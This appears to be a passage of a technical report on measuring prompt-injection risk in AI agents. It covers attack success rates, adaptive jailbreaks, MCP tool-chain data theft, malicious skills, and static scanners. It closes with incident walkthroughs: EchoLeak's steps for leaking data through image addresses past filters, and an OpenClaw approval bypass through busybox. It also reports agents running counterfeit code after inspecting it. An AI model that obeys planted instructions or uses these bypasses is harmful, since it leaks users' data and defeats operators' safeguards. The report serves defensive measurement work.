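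Two Anthropic system cards from September 2026 continue the trend. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

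*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. This suggests that indirect injections succeeded about 2.9% of the time, which looks close to the 2.0% for Opus 5. But the comparison means little unless we know how many attempts OpenAI's attackers had and whether they could adapt after a failure.

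Results for older models show how much the number of attempts can matter. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives a similar breakdown for Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
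| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The two rows for Opus 4.6 without safeguards show 0% and 78.6% after 200 attempts. A company that uses the model to write code would need a different figure from one that lets it click through websites.

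### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose a test has $n$ scenarios and a single attempt in scenario $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. If attempts are independent and the attacker doesn't improve, the expected share of scenarios in which at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big]$$

If an agent has $p_i = 0.01$ in every scenario, the attack success rate is 1% after one attempt per scenario and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, after 100. If attacks on another agent always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest, the rate is 1% after any number of attempts. A tester who makes only one attempt per scenario can't distinguish these agents, even though a persistent attacker would succeed against the first in far more scenarios.

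Real models seem to fall somewhere in between. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% chance of success in every case, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Some cases therefore resisted many more attempts than the average success rate would predict. The same is true of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where a uniform 17.8% chance per attempt would have made at least one success practically certain long before the 200th attempt.

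The formula also limits what one can infer for Opus 5. An attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts would rise to 12.6% after 100 if all scenarios were equally vulnerable, but would stay at 2.0% if the attack always succeeded in some scenarios and never in the others. Any other mix of scenarios would give a rate between these two, as long as the attacker doesn't learn from its failures.

Success rates from tests that allow 100 attempts are not always comparable. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment, and reported a success rate of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Those figures are the share of attacks that worked. Gray Swan's 63% for the same model also involved 100 attempts, but it is the chance that at least one attack in a series of 100 works. The attacks and settings also differed.

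Digital Applied (2026) gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. It is unclear whether these rates are shares of scenarios or of attempts. If 0.41% is a share of scenarios, Fable 5 is very hard to hijack. If it is a share of attempts, a test with 500 scenarios would have 410 successes in 100,000 attempts, and those successes could come from as few as three scenarios or as many as 410.

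### Adaptive attackers and duplicate attacks

An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to improve the next attempt, so $p_i$ rises during the series and the formula above understates the risk. The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user, trying to get forbidden help from the model. In tests on three Anthropic models, nearly all confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. Fixed templates, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a role-play, worked at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model.

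Most of the adaptive successes came within the first one or two rewrites, so a tester can learn more from a few adaptive attempts than from thousands of fixed ones. This is compatible with the steep rise for Opus 4.5 between ten and 100 attempts, because the attacks and models were different, but any general rule about how many attempts are enough seems doubtful.

Averaging fixed and adaptive attacks together hides the dangerous ones. Suppose a tester makes 50,000 fixed attempts with a 0.2% success rate and 1,000 adaptive attempts with an 8% success rate. The combined rate is 180 out of 51,000, or 0.35%. Adding more fixed attempts would lower it further, just as reading harmless files raised the office assistant's policy adherence rate.

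Duplicate attacks can raise or lower the measured success rate. If a tester tries ten distinct attacks and one works, the rate is 10%. If the tester then adds 90 slight rewordings of the successful attack, and they all work, the rate rises to 91%, though the tester has learned almost nothing new about the agent. Adding rewordings of a failed attack would lower the rate and make the agent look safer.

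GrantBox has a mild version of this problem. Its 500 attacks per model and mode reuse 50 malicious requests, so each request appears about ten times. The published rates for attacks that waste resources are consistent with 25 to 29 cases per model and mode, which probably means about three distinct malicious requests. The figures for that category could change a lot if the testers replaced one of them. Counting distinct attacks, or grouping the variants before calculating uncertainty, would keep readers from treating repeated requests as independent evidence.

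### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates meaningfully. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

They compare this to a drug trial. A trial can't show that a new treatment is better by comparing two-year survival on it with three-year survival on the old one, however large the sample. Yet similar comparisons are common in tests of AI models. One study of jailbreaks reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The rival was allowed one response per harmful request, while the new method generated 392 and kept the most promising. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least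 once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone achieves by sampling 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 unmodified harmful prompts, using a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged a success. An earlier study had found a success rate of 31% with a single try and 88% with the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies didn't use identical judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the best method's apparent effectiveness may come from its having about 50 tries.

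A threat model makes a success rate precise by specifying three things: the criterion for success, the distribution of the attacker's goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The tester must also specify how individual attempts are combined into a success. The same applies to agents, but there are more conditions to specify. These include the agent's tools and permissions, the user's tasks, the safeguards, and where the attacker can plant text. Tools matter because, for example, an assistant with no payment tool can't send money to a thief.

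By this standard, GrantBox's 79% and Gray Swan's 2.0% for Opus 5 don't measure the same thing. The number of attempts can't explain why the rate for Opus 5 is lower, because Gray Swan's attackers had 15 attempts and GrantBox's had one per case. The lower rate could still be due to fewer tools, a better model or attacks that were easier to resist.

The second condition, valid measurement, fails when the judge makes different errors on different systems. These errors distort the reported rate as NeuroTaint's did. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rate for the first system is 46%, which is consistent with a judge that recognises 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. The reported rate for the second is 60%, which is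 consistent with a judge that recognises 90% of the successes and miscounts 30% of the failures. A reader would conclude that the second system is less safe, although only the judge's errors differ.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found such a reversal in practice. They ran eight automatic judges on the same set of responses, which came from two models under the same attack. A human annotator found nearly equal success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the rates were 4.4% and 1.9%, so Llama 3 looked safer. With OpenAI Moderation, they were 3.5% and 7.7%, so Llama 3 looked less safe. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses that the human didn't count as successes, and 32 of these seem to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

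Researchers often don't define harm. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition and five developed their own. The human labels in their review come from one person, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth.

Both of these papers take their examples from chat models. With agents, some attacks are easier to score. A program can check whether money arrived in the thief's account, and two testers are unlikely to disagree about the result. It is harder to check whether a summary revealed something confidential or whether an edit to a tracker was sabotage, so for such outcomes a tester needs a judge with known error rates on each agent tested. Agents also add a source of error that chat models lack. Two agents may be equally easy to hijack, but if one often fails before it reads the planted text, it will have a lower attack success rate.

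### How severe a success was

An attack success rate counts a mislabelled task and a stolen payment equally. A scale published in July 2026 instead grades the agent's actions from L0 to L6, based on whether an action was reversible, whether it affected another party, and whether it gave the agent more privileges. The first two criteria already determine the weights in Ajar, but the third is new. It matters when an attack does no damage at first but makes a later attack possible, such as persuading the office assistant to give itself access to another mailbox.

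The levels are ordinal. L4 is worse than L2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so averaging the levels would be a mistake. A tester can instead report the share of runs that reached each level or higher.

The paper that introduced the scale tested it on AgentDojo's office tasks, with four models and two defences. A fixed program graded each run from the trace and the attacker's stated goal. A panel of three language models graded the same runs from a description without the program's labels. The panel's grades agreed closely with the program's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

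The grading revealed three kinds of case that the success rate doesn't show. In one, a defence had an attack success rate of zero but still let the agent leak information to an outsider through a tool that the defence didn't filter. This can happen because the usual check tests only whether the attacker's stated goal was met. If the attacker wants a payment and the agent is tricked into emailing out a customer list along the way, the check may count the attack as a failure.

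The three judges had an agreement of 0.91, but they were unreliable in some of the same cases. Most notably, they failed to recognise escalation chains, in which several steps build up to a larger gain in privilege. Adding more judges with the same weakness wouldn't help, but a rule that follows permissions through the trace might.

### Harm behind a correct result

*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that leave the user with exactly the result they asked for. An agent asked to do an ordinary task, such as removing personal details from a document, can choose among three programs that all claim to do it. All three produce the same correct file, but one is a counterfeit that also does something forbidden, such as sending data elsewhere, reading an unrelated file or writing outside its folder.

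The attacker here is a supply-chain attacker who controls one of the programs, whereas this report usually assumes an outsider. Neither the task nor the programs contain instructions to misbehave. The agent can read the code, so it could find the forbidden step before running it.

Each run gets two scores. $T_i$ is 1 if the output is correct, and $H_i$ is 1 if the log of the isolated environment contains a forbidden effect. Over $N$ runs, the outcome-to-execution gap is

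$$\mathrm{OEG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i H_i$$

This is the share of runs in which something forbidden happened but an output check would still pass. If a compromised run and a clean run have the same request, input and output, no method that uses only these can identify the compromised one better than chance.

In the first experiment, all 180 outputs were correct, but 27 runs had a forbidden effect, a gap of 15%. Across 20 models and 1,500 runs, agents completed the task in 1,412 runs and ran the counterfeit in 167. They ran it in 162 of 500 runs when it was the first search result, and in 5 of 1,000 when it was second or third.

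The first experiment suggests why. All 27 failures occurred in the 79 runs where the agent looked at only one program, and none in the 101 where it compared all three. When Xu and colleagues told agents to compare all the programs, failures with the counterfeit in first place fell from 27 of 60 to none. But comparison worked less well when the forbidden step was in a file that the program imports, and on copies of real public packages its benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Reading the code didn't guarantee a good decision either, since in all 27 failures the agent ran the counterfeit after inspecting it with the forbidden step in plain view.

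A low attack rate can depend on the model having a safe alternative, as it did for seven models that never ran the counterfeit when they had three programs to choose from. When the researchers offered them only the counterfeit, they ran it in 55 of 175 cases, with rates from 3 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14 of 25 for Kimi K3.

Llama 4 Maverick ran the counterfeit in 5.3% of its runs, compared with 29.3% for Kimi K2.5, but it completed only 6 of its 75 tasks, while Kimi completed all 75. Llama had used the counterfeit in 4 of the 6 tasks it completed, so a larger share of its completed tasks was compromised, 67% against Kimi's 29%. Six tasks are too few to say how much worse Llama did on this measure.

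A user might ask the office assistant for a program that turns PDF invoices into a table. If the assistant installs a counterfeit that leaks data, the table will still be correct, and the trace will contain an ordinary-looking call to run a command. A reachability figure would count the command as a privileged effect, but would reveal the leak only if the log also recorded what the command did.

### What a low success rate means when reachability is high

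A successful attack shows that an outsider can influence an action, which ordinary traces may leave uncertain. If a tester uses a supplier's email to get the office assistant to run a shell command, the lower bound on what an outsider can influence rises from 3/6 to 4/6. A failed attack doesn't reduce the upper bound, which stays at 6/6 until the operator blocks a path. Attack experiments also provide an estimate of how often a particular attacker succeeds on a path with a given number of attempts, which no reachability figure can provide.

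High reachability with a low success rate is probably normal for an agent with a strong recent model and no enforced policy. The low rate means that the model ignored most of the attacks in the test. But the agent's protection then depends almost entirely on the model, which the operator may replace with a cheaper one. Even an upgrade can raise the success rate, which on one matched set of adaptive jailbreaks was 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% for the newer Fable 5.1. Switching models does not change the agent's tools or permissions, so its availability fraction would stay the same.

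Even a low success rate can produce many successful attacks when there are many targets. If 10,000 companies used assistants like those in Gray Swan's test of Opus 5, and an attacker made 15 attempts on each, a success rate of 2.0% per company would mean about 200 successes. These might be concentrated among companies with similar setups, because the assistants would share a model and an attack that works on one is likely to work on others configured like it. Whether 2.0% is acceptable depends on what the attacker can make the assistant do. An operator might accept that rate for edits to a tracker that anyone can undo, but not for payments.

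It helps to measure the model and the surrounding system separately. The chance that an attack causes harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{hijack}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{hijack})$$

if the harm requires a hijacked model. Most injection tests measure only the product. A tester can estimate the last factor by dictating the model's output, as in the evaluation of Flowsh, where no attack succeeded even with the attacker in full control of what the model wrote. For the office assistant, the tester would simply order a payment to the thief's account and see what happens. If the payment goes through, the last factor is 1 for that attack, and a success rate of 2% means that only the model's judgement prevents the other 98%. If the payment tool accepts only accounts in the supplier register, the order fails, and it would fail just as surely with a model that obeys every email it reads.

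## Scans of real agent software: from possible paths to confirmed exploits

Attack experiments measure how often an attack works on an agent the tester has set up, not how common the same weaknesses are in the software people install. Several groups of researchers have looked for these weaknesses in published tools and agents, mostly by reading descriptions or source code. Two groups then ran the software to check their findings, and confirmed only 19% and 7% of the suspected weaknesses.

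### A census of tool servers

Many agents get their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers publish MCP servers, programs that each offer one or more tools, and users connect these servers to their agents. For *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and a list on GitHub.

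They looked for tools that an agent could use for one step of a data theft, in which the agent reads instructions that an outsider has planted, collects private data and sends it to the outsider. Each step needs a different kind of tool.

| Kind of tool | Example | Confirmed tools | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads outside content | Fetch a web page | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | Read a local file | 406 | 155 |
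| Sends data out | Send an email | 190 | 96 |

A language model first classified the tools by their names, descriptions and accepted inputs, and three reviewers checked its answers. This left 5,666 candidates. The researchers then had a real client, such as the programming assistant Cursor, use each tool, and checked the log for evidence that it worked. For example, a tool that reads private data might have to return a planted fake secret. 1,062 tools (8.7% of the initial set) on 370 servers (27.2%) passed.

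Against the reviewers' labels, the model's first classification had 85.5% precision and 98.0% recall, and its analysis of the logs had 95.1% precision and 98.8% recall. The reviewers agreed fairly well with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.72). However, they saw the model's answer and reasoning before labelling each tool, so these figures probably overstate both the model's accuracy and the reviewers' agreement.

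The 8.7% is best read as a lower bound, because its denominator includes tools that had no chance of being confirmed. About 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers couldn't get, and others needed complicated software or failed to run. If the 30% had an average number of tools, the confirmed share of the remaining tools would be 1,062 out of 8,561, or 12.4%. Counting all 5,666 candidates, confirmed or not, would give 46% of the full set of tools.

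### Why the census counts ingredients

The 27.2% includes servers that can fetch web pages but can't read private files or send anything, so it isn't the share of agents from which an outsider could steal data. The theft is possible only if one agent has all three kinds of tool, and only two of the 1,360 servers offered all three.

Most users connect several servers to an agent, but the census has no data on which ones they combine. If users picked servers at random from the census, about 4% of agents with five servers would have all three kinds of tool. The share would be 21% with ten servers and 60% with twenty.

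Real agents may need far fewer. The office assistant's mail tools are enough, because they read strangers' text, read the user's private messages and send email. The census classed only 11 tools as reading both strangers' text and private data, although any tool that reads an inbox arguably does both. Programming assistants tend to have built-in tools for reading files and running commands, so connecting a server that fetches web pages may give them all three abilities.

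To test whether complete sets lead to data theft, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools. They planted instructions in content the first tool would read, gave Cursor a routine request, and let it act without asking for approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest these tools were too unrelated for the model to combine them naturally.

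The choice of model made an even larger difference. The researchers tested seven models on one chain, using the same three tools to fetch a page, read a file and send an email. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 leaked the file in 45 of 60 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. GPT-5 may not resist other attacks as well, since most of GrantBox's attacks on it succeeded.

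### TrustProbe: from a path in code to verified harm

*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (September 2026) measures more directly whether reachable paths are exploitable. It uses its own testing tool, TrustProbe, to examine 11 open-source agents, eight of which have more than 10,000 GitHub stars.

The attacker here writes a skill, a package of instructions and code that users install to teach an agent a task. This supply-chain attacker has a stronger position than supplier B because the agent's software instructs the model to follow an installed skill.

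TrustProbe works in four stages:

1. **Find paths in the code.** It searches the agent's source code for operations on a list of sinks, then traces backwards through the functions that call them.
2. **Reach the operation.** For each path, a language model writes a plausible skill that should lead the agent to the sink. TrustProbe installs the skill and runs the agent. If the attempt fails, it can revise the skill, with a limit of eight rounds or 15 minutes for all paths to the same sink function.
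3. **Confirm that the attacker's data arrives.** Each skill contains a unique marker. The marker has to appear in an argument of the dangerous call, and the functions that were running at the time have to match the path.
4. **Verify the consequence.** The researchers look for a visible effect, such as the output of a harmless command, a changed test file or a request to a server they control.

| Stage | Paths remaining | Share of all paths |
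|---|---|---|
| Path found in the code | 1,566 | 100% |
| Agent reached the operation | 1,150 | 73.4% |
| Attacker's data arrived | 104 | 6.6% |
| Harm verified | 104 | 6.6% |

Of the 104 verified vulnerabilities, 49 let the attacker run a command of their choice. Another 27 exposed files, 22 allowed changes to files, five allowed network requests and one allowed code injection.

Counting paths in the code would have overstated the number of confirmed vulnerabilities by a factor of 15, and counting only the paths that the agent reached would still have overstated it by a factor of 11. Agents open files and run commands all the time, so the fact that an operation ran is little evidence of who chose its arguments.

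Harm followed in every case where the attacker's data arrived. This is less surprising given that the agents ran without approval prompts, and almost all of them without a sandbox, so there was little to stop the attacker's argument from taking effect. The 100% figure excludes every run in which the marker failed to arrive, so it is not a success rate per attempt.

The search may have missed some vulnerabilities because TrustProbe had limited time. It also required the marker to arrive word for word, so it would miss a skill that only influenced the decision to act. All the agents ran on the same model, deepseek-v4-flash, and another model might follow more or fewer of the malicious skills.

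The results don't directly apply to an outsider who can only send an email. When the researchers pasted the text of each successful skill into the user's message instead, only 33 of the 104 vulnerabilities could still be exploited. For OpenClaw, it was one of 24. OpenClaw's standing instructions require the model to check the installed skills and follow any that match the task, but this requirement doesn't cover pasted text. The test may exaggerate the drop, because the researchers had selected texts that worked as skills and didn't adapt them for user messages. But the pasted text still came from the user, whom an agent has more reason to obey than an outsider sending an email.

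### What approval settings blocked

Eight of the 11 agents have settings that forbid certain actions or require approval for them. These eight agents account for 89 of the 104 vulnerabilities. With the strictest usable settings, 31 of the 89 (34.8%) were still exploitable, and 22 of those 31 were in OpenClaw. The other seven agents had nine exploitable vulnerabilities left out of 65, and three of those agents had none.

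In nine of the 31 cases, the settings covered the action but the software never checked them. Kimi Code CLI, for instance, accepted rules that forbade running commands and editing files, but did not load them when it started. In the other 22 cases, the approval system did not cover the operation. OpenClaw's settings applied to commands but not to reading or writing files. Hermes Agent blocked its terminal tool, but its file search started its own shell.

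Such gaps can make an upper bound on reachability too low. An analyst who relied on Kimi's settings would have left the shell out of the graph, even though a skill could still reach it.

The 34.8% measures gaps in the software, not how well approval works with a person present. Nobody was there to approve anything in these tests, so the agent's requests were refused or left pending. Users who approve most prompts, as Claude Code's users reportedly do, might let some of the blocked attacks through. The logs show an explicit block for only 40 of the 58 attacks that stopped working. The other 18 failed without one, and if they had all worked on another try, the share still exploitable would be 49 out of 89, or 55%.

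### Static scanners and their lists of sinks

Many scanners only read the code, which is much faster than running an agent. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner that checks 22,000 lines of Python in under a second. On the paper's own benchmark of 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms, while two general-purpose scanners found 10 and 11.

More than half of those 42 flaws are exposed credentials or risky configurations, not paths from a source to a sink. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it can miss a path from a function that reads an email to another that runs a command. It also doesn't test whether an injection would work on the running agent.

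Real agents are a harder test than a benchmark of known flaws. The TrustProbe paper tested an older scanner, LLMSmith, on the four Python agents in its study. LLMSmith produced 333 reports, of which five were correct, and missed 15 of the 20 vulnerabilities that TrustProbe had verified. It missed them because its list of sinks has only three functions, two that run Python code and one that runs commands.

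Code scans can still find problems that an agent's trace would not show. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) reports 118 confirmed vulnerabilities from a scan of 15,452 MCP server repositories. In one of them, a tool downloads a report from a web service and runs part of it as code. This happens inside the server, without the downloaded text passing through the model, so the agent's log would show only an ordinary lookup.

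TrustProbe's lists are much longer than LLMSmith's, with 69 entries for Python and 115 for TypeScript, but even long lists can have gaps. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) points out that conventional lists, made for web applications, don't fit agents, which also write to memory, load skills and pass calls on to tools. TrustProbe's TypeScript list includes tool calls and requests to language models, but its Python list has no such categories, so its path counts are hard to compare between the two languages.

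If the list omits a sink, a reachability metric leaves that sink's effects out of its denominator, and out of its numerator too if they were reachable. The office run has an influence fraction of 3/5, or 60%. Without payments on the list, it would be 2/4, or 50%, and the harm fraction would fall from 1/5 to zero. Without deletions, the influence fraction would rise to 3/4, or 75%, because the deletion was not reachable under that rule. If the assistant had also saved B's account number to memory and the list included memory writes, the influence fraction would be 4/6, or 67%.

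*Beyond Predefined Sinks*, from October 2026, shows how large this effect can be in real code. Despite its title, the paper does not search for missing sinks. It starts from a fixed list and adds context to each operation, such as where the input may come from and whether there is a safeguard. In 67 repositories of agent software, its scanner found 23,866 sensitive operations and a possible link from an input to 41% of them. Grouping the paper's counts in different ways gives very different shares:

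| Operations counted as sinks | With a possible link | All operations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 categories | 9,821 | 23,866 | 41% |
| Reading, writing and deleting files | 7,183 | 9,778 | 73% |
| Running commands and dynamic code | 957 | 2,777 | 34% |
| Browser control, credentials and databases | 368 | 4,440 | 8% |

The low share in the last row doesn't mean that these operations are safe, because the scanner may miss links. A link doesn't prove a vulnerability either. The paper reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 had safeguards or restrictions on their use. The 22 were not a random sample, so 1/22 doesn't estimate the share of links that are exploitable.

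A tester who can't see an agent's code may not know which tools it has. In *Interrogators*, Samson (2025) used a language model to question an agent about its tools. In 20 runs on an agent with banking and Gmail tools, the model found the same nine tools every time but found the email reply tool in only 45%. Samson attributes the misses to a limit of five rounds of questions. A tester who made only one run could easily have left the reply tool out of the denominator.

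### Scores from public documents

Adversa AI, a security company, rates agents without collecting traces or testing them. Its AIRQ framework scores an agent's attack surface ($A$, from 1 to 10), its blast radius, meaning the damage it could do if compromised ($B$, from 1 to 10), and its defences ($D$, from 0 to 15). An automated pipeline of AI models collects public documents and assigns the scores, then people review flagged results and approve the final set. The overall score is

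$$\mathrm{AIRQ} = B \times \frac{A \cdot D/7 + 5}{A + 5}$$

$B$ multiplies everything else in the formula, so an agent that could do more damage always scores higher if $A$ and $D$ stay the same. This conflicts with the intended meaning of a high score, which is that an organisation can accept a more capable agent because its defences match its exposure. Suppose the office assistant without a shell has $A = 6$, $B = 4$ and $D = 4$, which gives a score of 3.06, labelled high risk by Adversa. If adding the shell raises $A$ to 7 and $B$ to 8, the score rises to 6.00, in the minimal-risk band, although the defences are no better. The three separate scores are therefore more useful than the total.

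One advantage of the attack-surface score over the census is that it applies to whole agents. An agent that reads outsiders' content, has access to private data and can send data out scores at least 4.8. The census counted these same three capabilities on separate servers.

Published attacks and vulnerabilities can add as many as two points to a factor's base score, which ranges from 0 to 4, so a well-studied agent can look worse than an equally weak one that nobody has tested. Undocumented defences earn little credit, even if they work. Adversa also acknowledges that two raters may give the same agent different scores. A buyer could use AIRQ to compare the documented default settings of several agents, but would need attack experiments to learn how often attacks succeed.

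### From published software to agents in use

A scan of published software gives a popular tool the same weight as one nobody uses. Of the 370 servers with confirmed tools in the census, only 82 had more than 100 stars on GitHub, and stars are a poor measure of use. The mix of tools in use also changes quickly. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools in which tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

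Scanning running servers avoids part of this problem. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found about 640 active MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and fully audited 414 of them. These servers were at least running, whereas a published repository may have no users. But such a scan can't find servers that run only on a user's own computer, and it doesn't show which agents connect to the servers it finds.

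Approval settings also matter. Zhao and colleagues cite usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let their agent act with full automatic approval. The team's own attack tests and TrustProbe's main results apply most directly to users with that setting.

The evidence closest to ordinary use comes from a further experiment in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, which installed 633 real skills from public collections and ran them on compatible agents. In 743 of 2,963 runs (25.1%), content from the skill reached a dangerous operation along a path that TrustProbe had examined. Even a benign skill that lists a command to run would count if the agent ran the command.

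This is a reachability rate for real skills, but its denominator counts runs instead of privileged effects. The requests were generic, so the rate could differ for the tasks people give their agents. The researchers turned 15 of the skills into working attacks with small edits, such as replacing a web address. They chose these 15 themselves, so it is unclear what share of the 743 runs an attacker could have exploited.

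## Incidents: what the metrics would have shown beforehand

Scans of published software show how common a weakness is. To check whether a metric would have flagged a weakness that turned out to matter, an analyst can take a documented case and compute the metric from what was known the day before it happened. The fractions below are computed from simple invented runs that fit the published descriptions of three cases.

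| Case | Source | Sink | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | An email from anyone | The user's browser loads an image | None |
| CVE-2026-22175, in OpenClaw (2026) | A message the agent reads | A shell command runs | None |
| Cline's issue-sorting agent (2026) | The title of a GitHub issue | A shell command runs, which leads to an unauthorised release | About 4,000 downloads of the release |

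EchoLeak and the OpenClaw flaw are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but have no known victims. For these two, "the day before" means the day before researchers reported the flaw.

### EchoLeak: data leaves without a tool call

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email. The discoverers' report, by Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how an email could make Copilot leak private data:

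1. An outsider sends a long email with sections on topics that employees often ask about, such as leave of absence. Each section contains instructions that seem to be meant for the recipient and never mention AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets the email through.
2. An employee asks Copilot about one of these topics, and Copilot retrieves the email.
3. Following the instructions, the model takes the most sensitive information in its context and puts it into the web address of an image in its answer.
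4. Copilot's filter, which removes outside links from answers, misses the address because it is written in an unusual format.
5. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. A browser policy allows images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on the list fetches any address it is given, so the data reaches the attacker's server.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, points out that the employee would have had to click a link if the image had not loaded automatically. In either version, the agent itself never calls a tool that sends anything.

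A trace of an ordinary question would contain a search, the retrieved documents and an answer. If the list of sinks includes only tool calls, this trace has no privileged effects, and the reachable-effect fraction is 0/0. A dashboard might well display that as 0%. A run in which the attack succeeded would give the same result.

Adding "load an image from an outside address" to the list of privileged effects would catch the attack, but the metric would still be 0/0 the day before because ordinary answers contain no such images. To get a warning, the analyst would have to count every display of an answer as a privileged effect, since displaying an answer can send a request to another server. A question that draws on an outsider's email would then score 1/1 under the availability, order and influence rules. Under the harm rule, if the stated harm is private data leaving the organisation, an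 analyst who trusted the link filter and the browser policy would get 0/1, and one who knew how to bypass them would get 1/1.

An analyst could have known about this sink in advance. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack that leaks private data through a link's URL and had already been seen in a dozen products.

Two other metrics would have been falsely reassuring. Privilege-escalation distance is 2 if the analyst draws one arrow from the inbox to the model and another from the model to an outside server. Adding the classifier, the link filter and the browser policy as barriers raises it to 5, although the attack got past all three. The retrieval risk score would have been too low if its weights came from citations. Ravia found that the email could instruct Copilot never to refer to it, so the most dangerous document in the bundle would have had a weight of zero.

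Aim Labs, which found the flaw, contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports that the fix was on Microsoft's servers. If the fix keeps all outside image addresses out of the answers, the harm fraction falls from 1/1 to 0/1. The influence fraction stays at 1/1 because outsiders' emails still influence the answers. The version that counts only tool calls stays at 0/0.

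After this path was closed, Copilot still had another flaw that let attackers extract data through a crafted web address. Microsoft patched it in August 2026, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). An analyst who had added the missing sink after EchoLeak but still treated email as the only source could have missed this flaw.

### CVE-2026-22175: a permission that covered too much

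OpenClaw can require a user's approval before it runs a shell command. In its allowlist mode, the user can choose "allow always", and OpenClaw stores the approval. *OpenClaw's exec allow-always can be bypassed via unrecognized multiplexer shell wrappers* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes a flaw involving busybox and toybox, two programs that each bundle many small tools, including a shell. If a user permanently approved a harmless command that ran through busybox, OpenClaw stored an approval for busybox itself instead of the program inside it. Any later command that ran through busybox then needed no approval.

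Xu and colleagues trace the path from source to sink. An attacker's message enters the prompt, the model turns it into a call to the command tool, and OpenClaw starts the program. In their example, the command reads the computer's password file. The approval check should have stopped the command after the model made the call and before OpenClaw started the program.

Ordinary traces would have shown that outside messages can influence commands, but probably not that the check was broken. If OpenClaw reads a message and then runs one command that the user has permanently approved, the fraction is 1/1 under the order rule, with or without the flaw. To notice the flaw, an analyst would need a log with two different commands run through busybox, where the user had approved only the first, and most logs probably contain no such pair. The log would also have to record why OpenClaw allowed the second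 command.

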